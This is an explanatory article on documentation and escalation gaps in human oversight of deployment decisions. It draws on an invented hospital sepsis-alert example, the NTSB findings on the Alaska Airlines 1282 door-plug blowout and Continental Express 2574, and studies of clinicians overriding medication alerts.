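# Documentation and escalation gaps in human oversight of AI deployment decisions

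## What counts as a documentation gap or an escalation gap?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to keep the system's risks within bounds by watching how it behaves, judging its output and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people, and that several people or departments often share. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight can be close or distant. In the usual scheme, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is "in the loop" to approve each decision, "on the loop" to monitor and deal with exceptions, or "over the loop" to set objectives and review aggregate performance. Over-the-loop oversight can handle large volumes of decisions, but it reveals harm to individuals late.

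Much of this work concerns the system itself rather than any one of its outputs. A *deployment decision* is a decision to release, change, restrict, keep running or withdraw an AI system, or to put into use a change made with AI help. Several people are involved in such decisions. They attach conditions, raise objections and promise to run checks, and safety then depends on whether these reach the people who come later. When they do not, the result is often an *omission*, a required or agreed safety step that nobody carried out. The usual definition in patient safety is wider. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, counts any failure "to do the right thing" that may lead to a bad outcome, whether or not anyone had agreed to do it.

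### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool is a form of *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or advice about a patient. It alerts the ward when a score is above 60. Nurses complain of false alarms, and the hospital's digital team wants to raise the threshold to 75. The project manager phones the clinical lead, who is uneasy because some patients who score between 60 and 75 do have sepsis, and the ward would no longer get alerts for them. She agrees on condition that someone checks every week for cases the tool has missed. The manager says that sounds sensible, but nobody writes the condition down or assigns anyone to do the check. The threshold goes up the following Monday, and the check never happens.

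In this story, the check gets lost somewhere between the proposal and the follow-up, even though no one refuses to do anything. This could happen at any stage along the way.

The proposal would change the tool's *configuration*, meaning everything that can alter a system's behaviour without building a new product: model version, instructions, thresholds, data links, permissions and switched-on features. Because nobody is building anything, the whole proposal may be one line in an IT ticket that gives the new threshold and the complaint about false alarms. That line may leave out the reason for the old threshold and any estimate of how many patients will lose their alert.

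*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, and the clinical lead tries to do this when she tells the manager about the patients between 60 and 75. An *override* is a human decision to act against a system's warning or recommendation, a rule, or a reviewer's objection. The manager would have made one if he had gone ahead despite her objection, but he accepts her condition instead. That condition is then the only trace of her objection, so if it is lost, her reason for worrying is lost too.

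Pressure from managers can also prevent overrides. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and had no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Anyone who later counted overrides in those offices would have found few, and could easily have concluded that the advisers agreed with the algorithm.

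At *sign-off*, a named person or body approves work to move to its next stage. The lead approves on a condition, but the ticket has a box for approval and no space for conditions, so the manager ticks the box and the condition is left out. A *documentation gap* is a decision, condition or piece of work that later people need to know about but cannot find in the record they use. The gap exists even if the manager wrote the condition in his own notebook and the lead remembers the call, because an analyst who opens the ticket in the spring will not find the condition there.

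A *handover* is the transfer of work and responsibility from one person, shift or team to another. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists what a human reviewer needs when an agent hands over work: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, the unresolved uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume. Someone taking over from another person needs the same things. Suppose the manager moves to another project after a month and leaves the ticket to his successor. She learns only of the action, which looks finished. She doesn't know that anyone had doubts, or whether she may put the threshold back.

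The follow-up check needed an *escalation owner*, the one person or role required to act on an escalated concern or explicitly hand it on. Without one, the lead can assume that the digital team runs the check because it has the data, while the digital team assumes that missed sepsis is a clinical matter. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system. The system had two formally designated overseers, and the researchers saw that responsibility might diffuse between them only when they wrote out the roles and decision thresholds. The outcome in the hospital is an *escalation gap*, a concern that someone raised but that reached nobody required and able to act on it. The lead's concern reached a manager who agreed with it but had no duty to do anything about missed cases.

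The check matters because clinicians adapt to the tools they use. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants made omission errors in 49.1% of scenarios without decision support, 8.3% when the software gave correct alerts, and 77.8% when it wrongly gave no alert. These percentages can't be applied directly to a sepsis threshold, because the scenarios concerned prescriptions and the experimenters made the software fail on purpose. But they give a reason to expect that staff who have come to rely on the sepsis tool may look less closely at a patient who scores 68 and triggers no alert than they would have before the hospital bought it.

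### Evidence afterwards, trigger beforehand

People use a record as evidence of what someone did, said or decided. They also use it to trigger the next step by alerting the person who has to take it.

The distinction has a history in hospitals. *Lessons from a Dinosaur*, Marc Berg's study of the medical record, calls the two functions accumulating inscriptions and coordinating events, and his *Accumulating and Coordinating* (1999) makes the same argument. At the end of the 19th century, Western physicians kept casebooks, a kind of diary, in their private offices. Few doctors indexed them, so finding an entry meant knowing the date of the visit. This was good enough for a doctor who worked alone and could rely on memory. In the first decades of the 20th century, American hospitals moved to one folder per patient. The folder travelled with the patient, so one professional could take up another's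 work without speaking to them. Standard forms in the folder could also stop a step from going ahead. A nurse might initiate a change in medication, but could not send off the order slip without a doctor's signature.

The project manager's notebook is a casebook in this sense. Even a better record might not have been enough. If he had written an honest note of the telephone call and filed it with the project's minutes, the note would have helped an inquiry, but it would not have made anyone look for missed cases on the first Friday. A recurring task in a named nurse's work list might have done that, or a change form that nobody could submit without entering a name beside the check.

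In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason divides a necessary action into four stages. A person has to form the intention, store it until the right time and place, carry it out, and monitor whether it is going to plan. An omission can begin at any stage, which is why Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent type of error. Forgetting intentions is perhaps the most common storage failure, since people seldom act on an intention at once. Reason adds from his own experience that people quite easily forget things others have asked them to do.

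By Reason's account, the weekly check was easy to forget because someone else had suggested it, it had no start date, and somebody would have had to remember it every week. Reason writes about individuals, not organizations like hospitals, but a record that prompts the next step does for a group roughly what a reminder does for a person. The missing trigger therefore probably explains most omissions like the one in the example, where the people involved neither opposed the step nor hid anything, but had nothing to remind them of it. This inference is based on how memory works, not on a count of cases. Factories also rely on records to prompt the next step, as became clear after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024.

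### Unraised, lost or rejected

Six months later in the invented hospital, a patient with a score of 68 gets antibiotics many hours late. A reviewer opens the ticket and finds a new threshold and an approval but no mention of missed cases, so very different events could have led to what the ticket records.

Perhaps nobody ever raised the concern, which is common even when people have noticed a danger. In an experiment reported in *Walking the Plank*, 28 of 68 participants were concerned about the safety of a research assistant who was testing a bench, and 16 of those 28 did not say so. Hospital staff, too, can notice a problem without regarding it as something they can speak about. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, based on 165 interviews with staff at three hospitals in two countries, identifies several influences on that judgement, including how certain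 people are that something is wrong and whether the problem has come to seem normal. Records are little help in detecting this silence. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure doesn't show how often officers agreed with the algorithm and how often they had doubts but kept them to themselves.

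An escalation gap exists only when someone raises a concern and it doesn't reach anyone who has to act on it, as with the lead's warning in the telephone call.

In the remaining case, the right people heard the concern and rejected it. A hospital committee might have considered the weekly check and decided that the nurse's time would be more useful elsewhere. Research on how people respond to warnings supports keeping this case separate from a lost concern. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) studthe transcripts of 45 flightdeck conversations before crashes and near misses, and argues that good listening means engaging with a concern, which may include disagreeing with it. A junior doctor who voices a wrong diagnosis, for instance, needs a colleague to disagree. The same researchers turned their findings into a coding scheme in *The Ecological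 Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), which separates declining a request from dismissing it and from "token listening", where the listener shows no real engagement. Their example of a sound refusal is US Airways flight 1549, which struck birds shortly after take-off in 2009. The controller suggested returning to the airport, the captain said he was unable to, and the crew landed the aircraft in the Hudson River with no deaths.

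A rejection can also be disastrous. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers warned that the seals on the rocket booster could fail and cost lives. According to Pandolfo and colleagues, the managers who heard the warning understood it and waived it, partly because earlier flights had come to no harm. There was no escalation gap at their level, since they had the authority to decide and rejected the concern. It may still not have reached everyone above them, because a concern can be rejected at one level and not passed on to the next. When the people in charge record a rejection and their reasons, the decision may still be bad, but the escalation has worked, and others can see who decided and challenge the judgement. If the hospital committee had rejected the check and kept no minutes, the reviewer would have a documentation gap without an escalation gap.

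Some cases fit the scheme badly. An escalation owner may say "noted" and then do nothing. The concern reached the right person, so strictly there is no escalation gap, and the failure is the owner's omission. Pandolfo and colleagues give an extreme instance from 1962, when a South African airliner's crew repeated back a controller's instruction to descend, did not descend, and collided with another aircraft. Other cases are unclear because outsiders cannot see what happened inside an organisation. Six months before the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, a resident used a public blog to warn of dangerous living conditions. The organisation that managed the building neither responded nor investigated. Pandolfo and colleagues label this "no response, ignoring, and/or inaction", which does not show whether anyone with authority had taken in the warning.

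### Why omissions are hard to study

A check that nobody ran is harder to count than a wrong dose because it leaves no event to record, and some standard methods for measuring harm deliberately exclude such omissions. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, describe a method that hundreds of hospitals had adopted by then. Reviewers read a random sample of patient records and look for "triggers", clues to possible harm such as a readmission within 30 days. They count harm from care that staff actively delivered and exclude, as far as possible, harm from care that staff left out. For example, they count a brain bleed after a patient receives anticoagulants, but not a stroke after doctors failed to treat high blood pressure, although Griffin and Resar call that a medical catastrophe. By the same rule, the late antibiotics in the invented hospital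 would probably not be counted. Reviewers can refer omissions they notice to others, but those omissions are not included in the harm rate.

Voluntary reports miss most errors, since Griffin and Resar put the share that anyone ever reports at 10 to 20 percent. Reading whole charts is also limited by poor, incomplete, confusing or conflicting entries, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety resource. Omissions are harder still to identify, because the reviewer can show that the missing weekly check was an omission only by showing that someone had required it or agreed to it. The lead's condition would have proved this, but nobody wrote it down. The surviving papers show only that the hospital changed a threshold with proper approval and that a patient happened to score below it.

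Researchers can get round this when they know independently what should have happened. The designers of the prescribing experiment knew in each scenario whether an alert was due. Cockpit recorders keep conversations whether or not anyone thought them worth noting, which is why studies of responses to warnings rely on aviation. Such evidence is rare elsewhere. Of 46 empirical studies of responses to safety concerns that Pandolfo and colleagues cite from an earlier review, two observed natural behaviour; the rest used self-reports or hypothetical situations. The cockpit transcripts are biased, though, because they come from flights that crashed or nearly did, so they cannot show how often a crew drops a concern on an ordinary flight that lands safely.

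## How does unrecorded work cause a later safety step to be skipped?

Aircraft makers specify every bolt in their engineering drawings, so investigators can often tell from wreckage that somebody left one out, even when no record mentions it. This makes aviation one of the few fields where they can trace an omission from a missing record to an accident.

On 5 January 2024, a *door plug* broke away from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit, and this one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. The aircraft was a Boeing 737-9 that the airline had owned for about three months. The crew landed safely, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

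The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the aircraft left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding up and out of its frame. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage, had fitted the bolts at its plant in Wichita. Someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, later removed them so that workers could reach faulty rivets, and nobody put them back. The plug had gradually moved upwards by fractions of an inch on flights before the accident.

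### What the removal record was for

Boeing required a *removal record* whenever someone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. Creating one cancelled the earlier quality approvals. The record listed the steps for restoring the part, the sign-offs required from mechanics and inspectors along the way, and a final quality sign-off. Staff created these records in Boeing's production software and linked each one to the job that required the removal. The software kept a job open until someone had cleared everything linked to it.

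A removal record was the only thing in the routine build that would have prompted an inspector to check the bolts. Fuselages arrived at Renton with their plugs already installed, and the door team normally checked only a plug's gap and fit from the outside. If someone opened a plug without creating a removal record, inspectors had no evidence that anyone had touched the bolts, and the earlier approval still stood even though it no longer described the aircraft. An approval can become outdated in the same way when someone changes a setting in software that has already passed review.

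### Five rivets

The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found faults in five rivets on the frame just in front of the plug. They recorded the faults in the production software and in the Shipside Action Tracker, a log staff used to ask for help and follow up on requests. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed the rivets, so Spirit's workers at Renton had to replace them.

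On 6 September, a mechanic and an inspector from Spirit recorded the job as done. Boeing's quality staff wrote the same day that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Boeing's inspectors caught the false record quickly because it identified which rivets to check. When somebody later opened the plug without recording it, the inspectors had no entry to check.

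Replacing the rivets properly meant opening the plug, which Boeing reserved for its own staff. Spirit's workers had to wait for access, and Boeing's managers escalated the request from the first-line leaders to the second-level managers on 14 September, then to the third tier, which included the director, on Sunday 17 September. A second-level supervisor found that nobody on duty could open a plug and that the work would have to wait for the door team. At 18:15 that evening, someone wrote in the tracker: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first."

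At 07:00 on Monday, a new entry recorded the door manager's report that a mechanic was opening the door. By 11:00, a Spirit manager had confirmed that his workers had access. The plug was open by mid-morning (the NTSB gives 10:53 in one place and 10:35 in another), but no one had created a removal record.

Spirit's workers finished the rivets, and on the evening of 19 September somebody closed the plug without its bolts. Boeing allowed only door team members to close a plug, and none was on shift. Other workers fitted the interior wall panels over it. On 20 September, a quality inspector gave final sign-off on the job under which staff had first reported the rivets.

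### A reminder in the wrong log

The people worried about the rivets passed their request up through three tiers of management until it reached someone who could arrange access, and Spirit's workers got to the rivets within a day of the request reaching the top tier. The escalation worked, but the documentation failed, even though someone had written down the need for a removal record less than thirteen hours before the tracker showed a mechanic opening the door.

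That reminder was in a tracker that Boeing treated as a means of communication, not as a production record, and that Spirit's staff could not see. A removal record in the production software would have held the rivet job open until an inspector had signed for the bolts, but the tracker entry did not hold up any work. The entry also set a condition ("if removal needed") without naming who should decide whether it applied. It shows that somebody at Boeing knew the rule, but on the Monday morning, following the rule depended on the right person reading the entry and remembering to act.

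Escalation may have made the omission slightly more likely, since three tiers of managers were waiting for access to the rivets but apparently not for a removal record. This is a guess about motives, and the NTSB could not settle the matter. Several production workers told its investigators they felt pressure to meet deadlines, but most of them did not think it undue. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024 but dropped it after a long strike halted production.

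Inexperience is a better-supported explanation, but it is also incomplete. The one door team member who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, and he was on leave on both days. A team lead on duty said he had told the door manager that opening a plug would take special tools. He told investigators that he did not have those tools and had never opened a plug. The three other door team members who went to the fuselage that morning had never opened one either. But all the door team members the NTSB interviewed had created removal records for other work, so if one of them opened the plug, that person had at least created such a record before.

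### Signatures for the work on the list

The inspector who gave the final sign-off told investigators that she did so without looking at the aircraft. She had verified that someone had signed every listed step connected with the rivet repair, so the job appeared complete. That check could not reveal work that nobody had listed.

However, Boeing's review after the accident found that, contrary to training, the inspector had not repeated any of the inspections the job called for before the final sign-off. Staff had also made a mistake earlier, on 1 September, when they gave the job a "short stamp", a mark showing that part of the work was complete, without clearly defining what remained. The NTSB thought that a correct short stamp might have led someone to re-inspect the area for problems such as open holes, although no step in the job mentioned the plug's bolts.

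Even a careful inspection of the cabin on 20 September would have come too late, because the wall panels already hid the plug. An inspector would have had to check the plug after it was closed and before the panels were fitted, a window of probably a few hours. The removal record was meant to prompt that check.

Other people could see the bare plug during those hours. On the evening of 19 September, Boeing staff texted each other about how to restore the interior, and one of them attached a photograph of the closed plug. It shows no hardware in three of the four bolt positions, and the fourth is out of sight. The evening shift did not work on plugs, and the NTSB concluded that none of them would have known how to secure one. Without a list of the required hardware, they had little reason to notice that bolts were missing.

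### Working out what happened from other traces

That photograph became one of the investigators' best pieces of evidence. They had no record of the plug being opened or closed, so they collected records made for other reasons: tracker entries, emails, texts, timecards and the badge logs for the fuselage. They also took statements and interviewed 17 people from the production line. Other evidence showed the plug still open at 17:09 on 19 September, and the photograph, sent at about 18:39, showed it closed, so someone had closed it within those ninety minutes.

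The bolt holes in the recovered plug had none of the damage that bolts would have caused if they had been in place when the plug tore free, but faint outlines remained where washers had once sat. The bolts had therefore been fitted and then removed before the plug began to move.

The badge logs and security video were both of limited use. The logs showed the door manager, the team lead and three door workers at the fuselage on the morning of the opening. But Boeing's senior vice president of quality testified that employees did not usually badge into their normal work area, so a missing badge record could not rule anyone out. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened three and a half months after the work.

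Memory was no more reliable. A technician recalled finding the plug open on a stand on 18 September and strapping it against the fuselage, but he identified the aircraft only by checking production records afterwards. The senior vice president told reporters in June 2024 that Boeing knew that the crew who prepare aircraft for moving outdoors had closed the plug. At the NTSB's hearing in August, after investigators took her through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

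The NTSB never established who opened the plug, who closed it or why nobody created a removal record. The door manager stated that he had no independent memory of asking anyone to open it. Investigators never found the bolts, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that they believed someone had probably thrown them away. Because the NTSB did not know who did the work, it could not judge whether that person had enough training to understand why the record mattered. The right remedy depends on whether the person did not know the rule or knew it and skipped it.

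### Ten years of failed corrections

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the "training, guidance, and oversight" that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently. It named ineffective supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as a contributing cause.

The removal process had been going wrong for at least ten years. Boeing substantially revised its written instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. By the time it built the Alaska Airlines aircraft, the instruction was more than 50 pages long and listed more cases in which staff did not need a removal record than cases in which they did. One Boeing executive said that when people failed to follow the instruction, the company added text to clarify it, which made it more complex. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing disclosed nine regulatory compliance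 issues involving the instruction, and the FAA raised another seven. Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about the process from 2020 to 2023, including a reminder to all employees eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton but did not cite the removal instruction in any of them, although they knew of the problem. The FAA also normally destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case. Both practices made it hard for its staff to recognise a fault that had recurred under several different descriptions. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's *Boeing's Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

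It is hard to tell how often workers opened plugs without a record. Boeing searched its production software and found 62 cases since 2018 in which staff had documented opening or removing a plug, all with a removal record. But the search could find only documented cases, so it would have missed the one on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Inspections of other 737-9s after the accident are better evidence, and the bolts were in place on every aircraft inspected. Unrecorded openings may have been rare, or there may have been others where whoever closed the plug remembered the bolts.

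The NTSB made 8 new recommendations to Boeing and 11 to the FAA. It said Boeing should make the removal instruction clear and concise, train staff in it regularly, and replace informal on-the-job learning with a defined list of tasks and a record of who has mastered them. It said the FAA should change its systems so that inspectors can spot recurring failures, and should keep its records for more than five years.

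The NTSB also backed a new design for the plug, which Boeing hoped to introduce on new aircraft in 2026. The design adds retaining devices that must be engaged before workers can fit the wall panels, and cords that keep removed bolts hanging beside their holes. These changes are probably the strongest of the set for this part, because they work even when nobody has created a record, but they do nothing for the aircraft's thousands of other parts.

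Since 2024, a rule that Boeing adopted on its own has allowed only staff with additional training to start a removal record. This should reduce mistakes in the records, but it also means fewer people can create one when the usual expert is away, as he was that September.

### Continental Express flight 2574

An earlier accident shows that a partial record can fail in much the same way. On 11 September 1991, Continental Express flight 2574, a small Embraer 120 airliner, broke up over Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The night before, mechanics in Houston had started to replace the de-icing strips on the front edges of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the top of the tail. According to the NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574, In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), an inspector on the evening shift climbed up to help and removed the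 upper screws from the right side and then the left, about 47 on each side. The lower screws on the left side stayed in.

The night shift finished the right side and left the left side for another night, believing that nobody had started on it. The tail was about 20 feet above the ground, so no one below could see its upper surface. Workers had also moved the aircraft out of the hangar into the dark. Its first flight in the morning was uneventful. On the second, the left front edge tore away as the aircraft was descending at 260 knots.

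The airline's work cards had space on the back for recording unfinished work. The evening supervisor did not hand them out because they were in a package for the night shift, and he had begun the job early only to reduce that shift's workload. The evening inspector wrote in the inspectors' handover log at 22:30, but his night-shift colleague had already read it at 22:05. An earlier entry might not have helped much, because he wrote that he had helped the mechanic remove the de-icing strips but did not mention loose panels or the left side. Word of the missing screws was not passed on in spoken handovers either.

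He had also put the screws in a bag and left it on the lift mechanics used to reach the tail. A night-shift mechanic remembered seeing the bag, but his supervisor had not assigned him to that aircraft. The bag might have reminded someone who knew where the screws came from, but anyone else could not have worked that out from where it was left. Boeing's cords are meant to prevent this by keeping removed bolts at their holes.

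A night-shift inspector signed off the new strip on the right side after only a cursory walk around the tail. The work card listed a full inspection as required, but he believed the job did not need one. The NTSB thought he and the airline were wrong about this. It also pointed out that the evening inspector was no longer an independent check once he began removing screws himself.

The two cases differ in what better paperwork could have achieved. Continental Express had clear handover procedures, and the NTSB concluded that they could have prevented the accident if staff had followed them. This is plausible, because the night shift was already on the same tail refitting the same kind of screws, and one accurate line on a card would probably have been enough. At Boeing, the instruction was part of the problem. The investigations differed too. The NTSB began interviewing Continental Express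 staff two days after the crash, when they could still describe the previous shift almost hour by hour, and the inspector told investigators what he had done with the screws.

Even with that much detail, the Board's members disagreed about the cause. The majority attributed it to maintenance and inspection staff who did not follow procedures, and treated management's failure to ensure compliance as a contributing factor. John Lauber dissented. He thought the probable cause should begin with management's failure to establish a corporate culture that encouraged and enforced the approved procedures, and that the workers' failures followed from it. The aircraft's older records give his view some support. After an engine exceeded its torque limit in 1990, nobody made the required entry in the engine log, and in 1991 a mechanic balanced a repaired control surface on homemade blocks because the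 approved equipment was apparently misplaced.

In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB put the company's failings first. It had not identified a worker to blame, and ten years of evidence that staff found the removal process hard to follow also made it difficult to treat the missing record as one person's lapse.

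## What do records of overridden warnings leave out?

Nobody created a record when someone opened the door plug at Boeing's factory. Prescribing software, by contrast, automatically logs each warning and each decision to override it. Researchers have used these logs for more than twenty years, which makes medication alerts the most studied case of people overriding software advice. The logs record nearly every event, but they often lack the reason for a decision and rarely show whether anyone did what they promised.

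### How a medication alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against information such as the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies. If the order matches a rule, for instance because two drugs interact dangerously, the software shows a pop-up alert. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The system had three levels of alert. If an interaction was life-threatening, the system blocked the order until the prescriber stopped one of the drugs. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could override the alert but had to choose a reason from a menu. Alerts about minor interactions appeared without interrupting the prescriber.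 In the override menu, prescribers could say they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already tolerated the combination, or that there was no good alternative. They could also choose "Other", which had a free-text box. Prescribers could order follow-up blood tests at that point too. The system stored the two drugs, the date, the prescriber and the chosen reason.

From 2009 to 2011, prescribers received 24,849 of these alerts and overrode 60% of them, although the hospital group had already cut back its alert rules to reduce false alarms. Slight and colleagues picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides from each, 496 in all. Their results therefore describe heavy overriders, who may differ from other prescribers.

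A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, because the drugs together put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The panel judged mainly by the pair of drugs, so it may have counted some overrides as inappropriate when the prescriber had a good reason for a risky combination. The most common reason prescribers gave for overriding was "Will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. They chose "Other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times (3.6% of all overrides).

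The researchers then read the patients' charts for the 338 overrides that the panel had accepted, to see whether prescribers had done what they said. When a prescriber had promised monitoring, the researchers looked for a test ordered within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. They found a test in 43 of 121 cases (35.5%). Prescribers who promised to adjust a dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Some patients may have had tests at clinics outside the hospital group, so the true figures could be higher. Across all types of reason, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the intended action.

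The log has the same entry whether or not the prescriber ordered the test. Records of overrides fail in four separate ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### No reason stored

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The software required a reason, but its menu included "No overridden reason selected", which doctors chose for 37.7% of overrides. The most common choice, at 43.4%, was "Physician approved override", which records only that an override took place. The log therefore has no clinical reason for about four in five overrides.

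The reason for an override may still be recorded outside the alert log. When Slight and colleagues looked up the 80 overrides marked "Other" with no explanation, they found a potential reason in the patient's notes for 70, most often that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. A colleague reading the notes could probably have reconstructed the decision, but an analyst with only the alert log could not. Whether an override is a documentation gap therefore depends on which records the reader has.

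### A reason chosen to close the window

Doctors type some entries only to get past the warning screen. In Riyadh, they typed free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A plausible reason picked from a menu is much harder to question. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9%. The most common reason given was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. But physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and select something meaningless, such as the default option.

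The menu may not have included the prescribers' real reasons. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning, which is probably why many prescribers went ahead. None of the nine most common reasons listed by Masud and colleagues covers that situation. "Allergy information not correct", which might have led someone to fix the patient's allergy list, made up 0.4%. Prescribers who can't find their real reason in a menu have to pick another, so some of the promised precautions were probably never planned.

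### A true reason that creates no task

A prescriber can sincerely intend to monitor a patient and still not do it. In the system that Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers had to order a test separately from choosing a reason for the override. Anyone who put off the order had to remember it, in some cases for up to 12 weeks, and James Reason's work on human error suggests that people often forget intentions they have to store. The charts can't show how many of the 78 missing tests were forgotten and how many were promised only to close the warning window.

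Follow-through also varied by job. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 67 of 143 cases and nurses in 49 of 59. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for other differences between the groups, so the gap may reflect their patients or workload as much as the clinicians themselves.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that promises were just as common with a newer alert at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases, and in 661 of those overrides they promised to do something later, usually to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

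This alert did come with a task attached, because a routine blood test was already ticked on the screen. Doctors placed that order in 28.2% of alerts, but it then needed a signature, and they signed fewer than a third of the orders they had placed. About 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order. Putting the task in the window therefore doesn't guarantee that it happens, at least when the window opens before the doctor has seen the patient. One doctor wrote in the comment box: "Never met him yet. This field is too early". (A completed test also helps only if someone reads the result.)

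### A log nobody reviews

Doctors in the Riyadh hospitals overrode about 4,500 alerts a day, far more than any committee could read, but a small sample would have revealed a good deal. Almost 80% of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could trigger several of them with one prescription. Alsaidan and colleagues recommended that the hospitals set up a committee to review the alerts and change the rules.

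In the Alabama log, 52% of the alerts were for a drug the patient had received after someone recorded the allergy, which suggests that many of the allergy entries were wrong or too broad. An uncorrected entry can keep triggering alerts, and patients in the study had an average of 11 alerts each.

Free text is especially useful to a reviewer. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers 560 explanations that clinicians in Chicago typed during three pilot studies. In some, clinicians mentioned a symptom or diagnosis that would have prevented the alert if it had been in the patient's problem list. A reviewer could use these explanations to correct the list or the rule. Comments in the kidney study included "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician) and "Does not have CKD", which suggest that alerts went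 to the wrong doctor or were about the wrong patient.

Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts directly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning about unverified medicines that appeared whenever a doctor started the check before the pharmacist had finished. Override logs can expose faults like this one, but not an alert that has stopped appearing, because it produces no overrides to record.

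### Many overrides are correct

Doctors who override nearly every alert may be careless, or the alerts may be poor. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. These shares vary partly because each research team developed its own criteria.

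Even in Riyadh, reviewers judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79.5%) appropriate. That rate can't be applied to all 4.2 million overrides, because the sample had similar numbers of most alert types, while most of the hospitals' alerts were about duplicates. The differences between types are more informative, with reviewers accepting 32 of 37 overrides of duplicate alerts but only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about a new drug allergy.

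A low acceptance rate can be justified even for alerts about serious dangers. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers initially accepted 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, but the pharmacists who checked the orders made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One frequent alert warned about two anticoagulants that a doctor had prescribed within 14 days of each other, even though the patient was not taking both at once.

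Override rates also depend on the clinician's specialty and the patient's history with the drug. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. The override rate for all other patients was about 4%.

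An alert can improve care even when most doctors override it. Samal and colleagues had tested their kidney alert in a randomised trial, and blood pressure improved more among patients whose doctors saw it. Those doctors ordered treatment in line with the recommendation in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% without the alert. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and followed its advice later.

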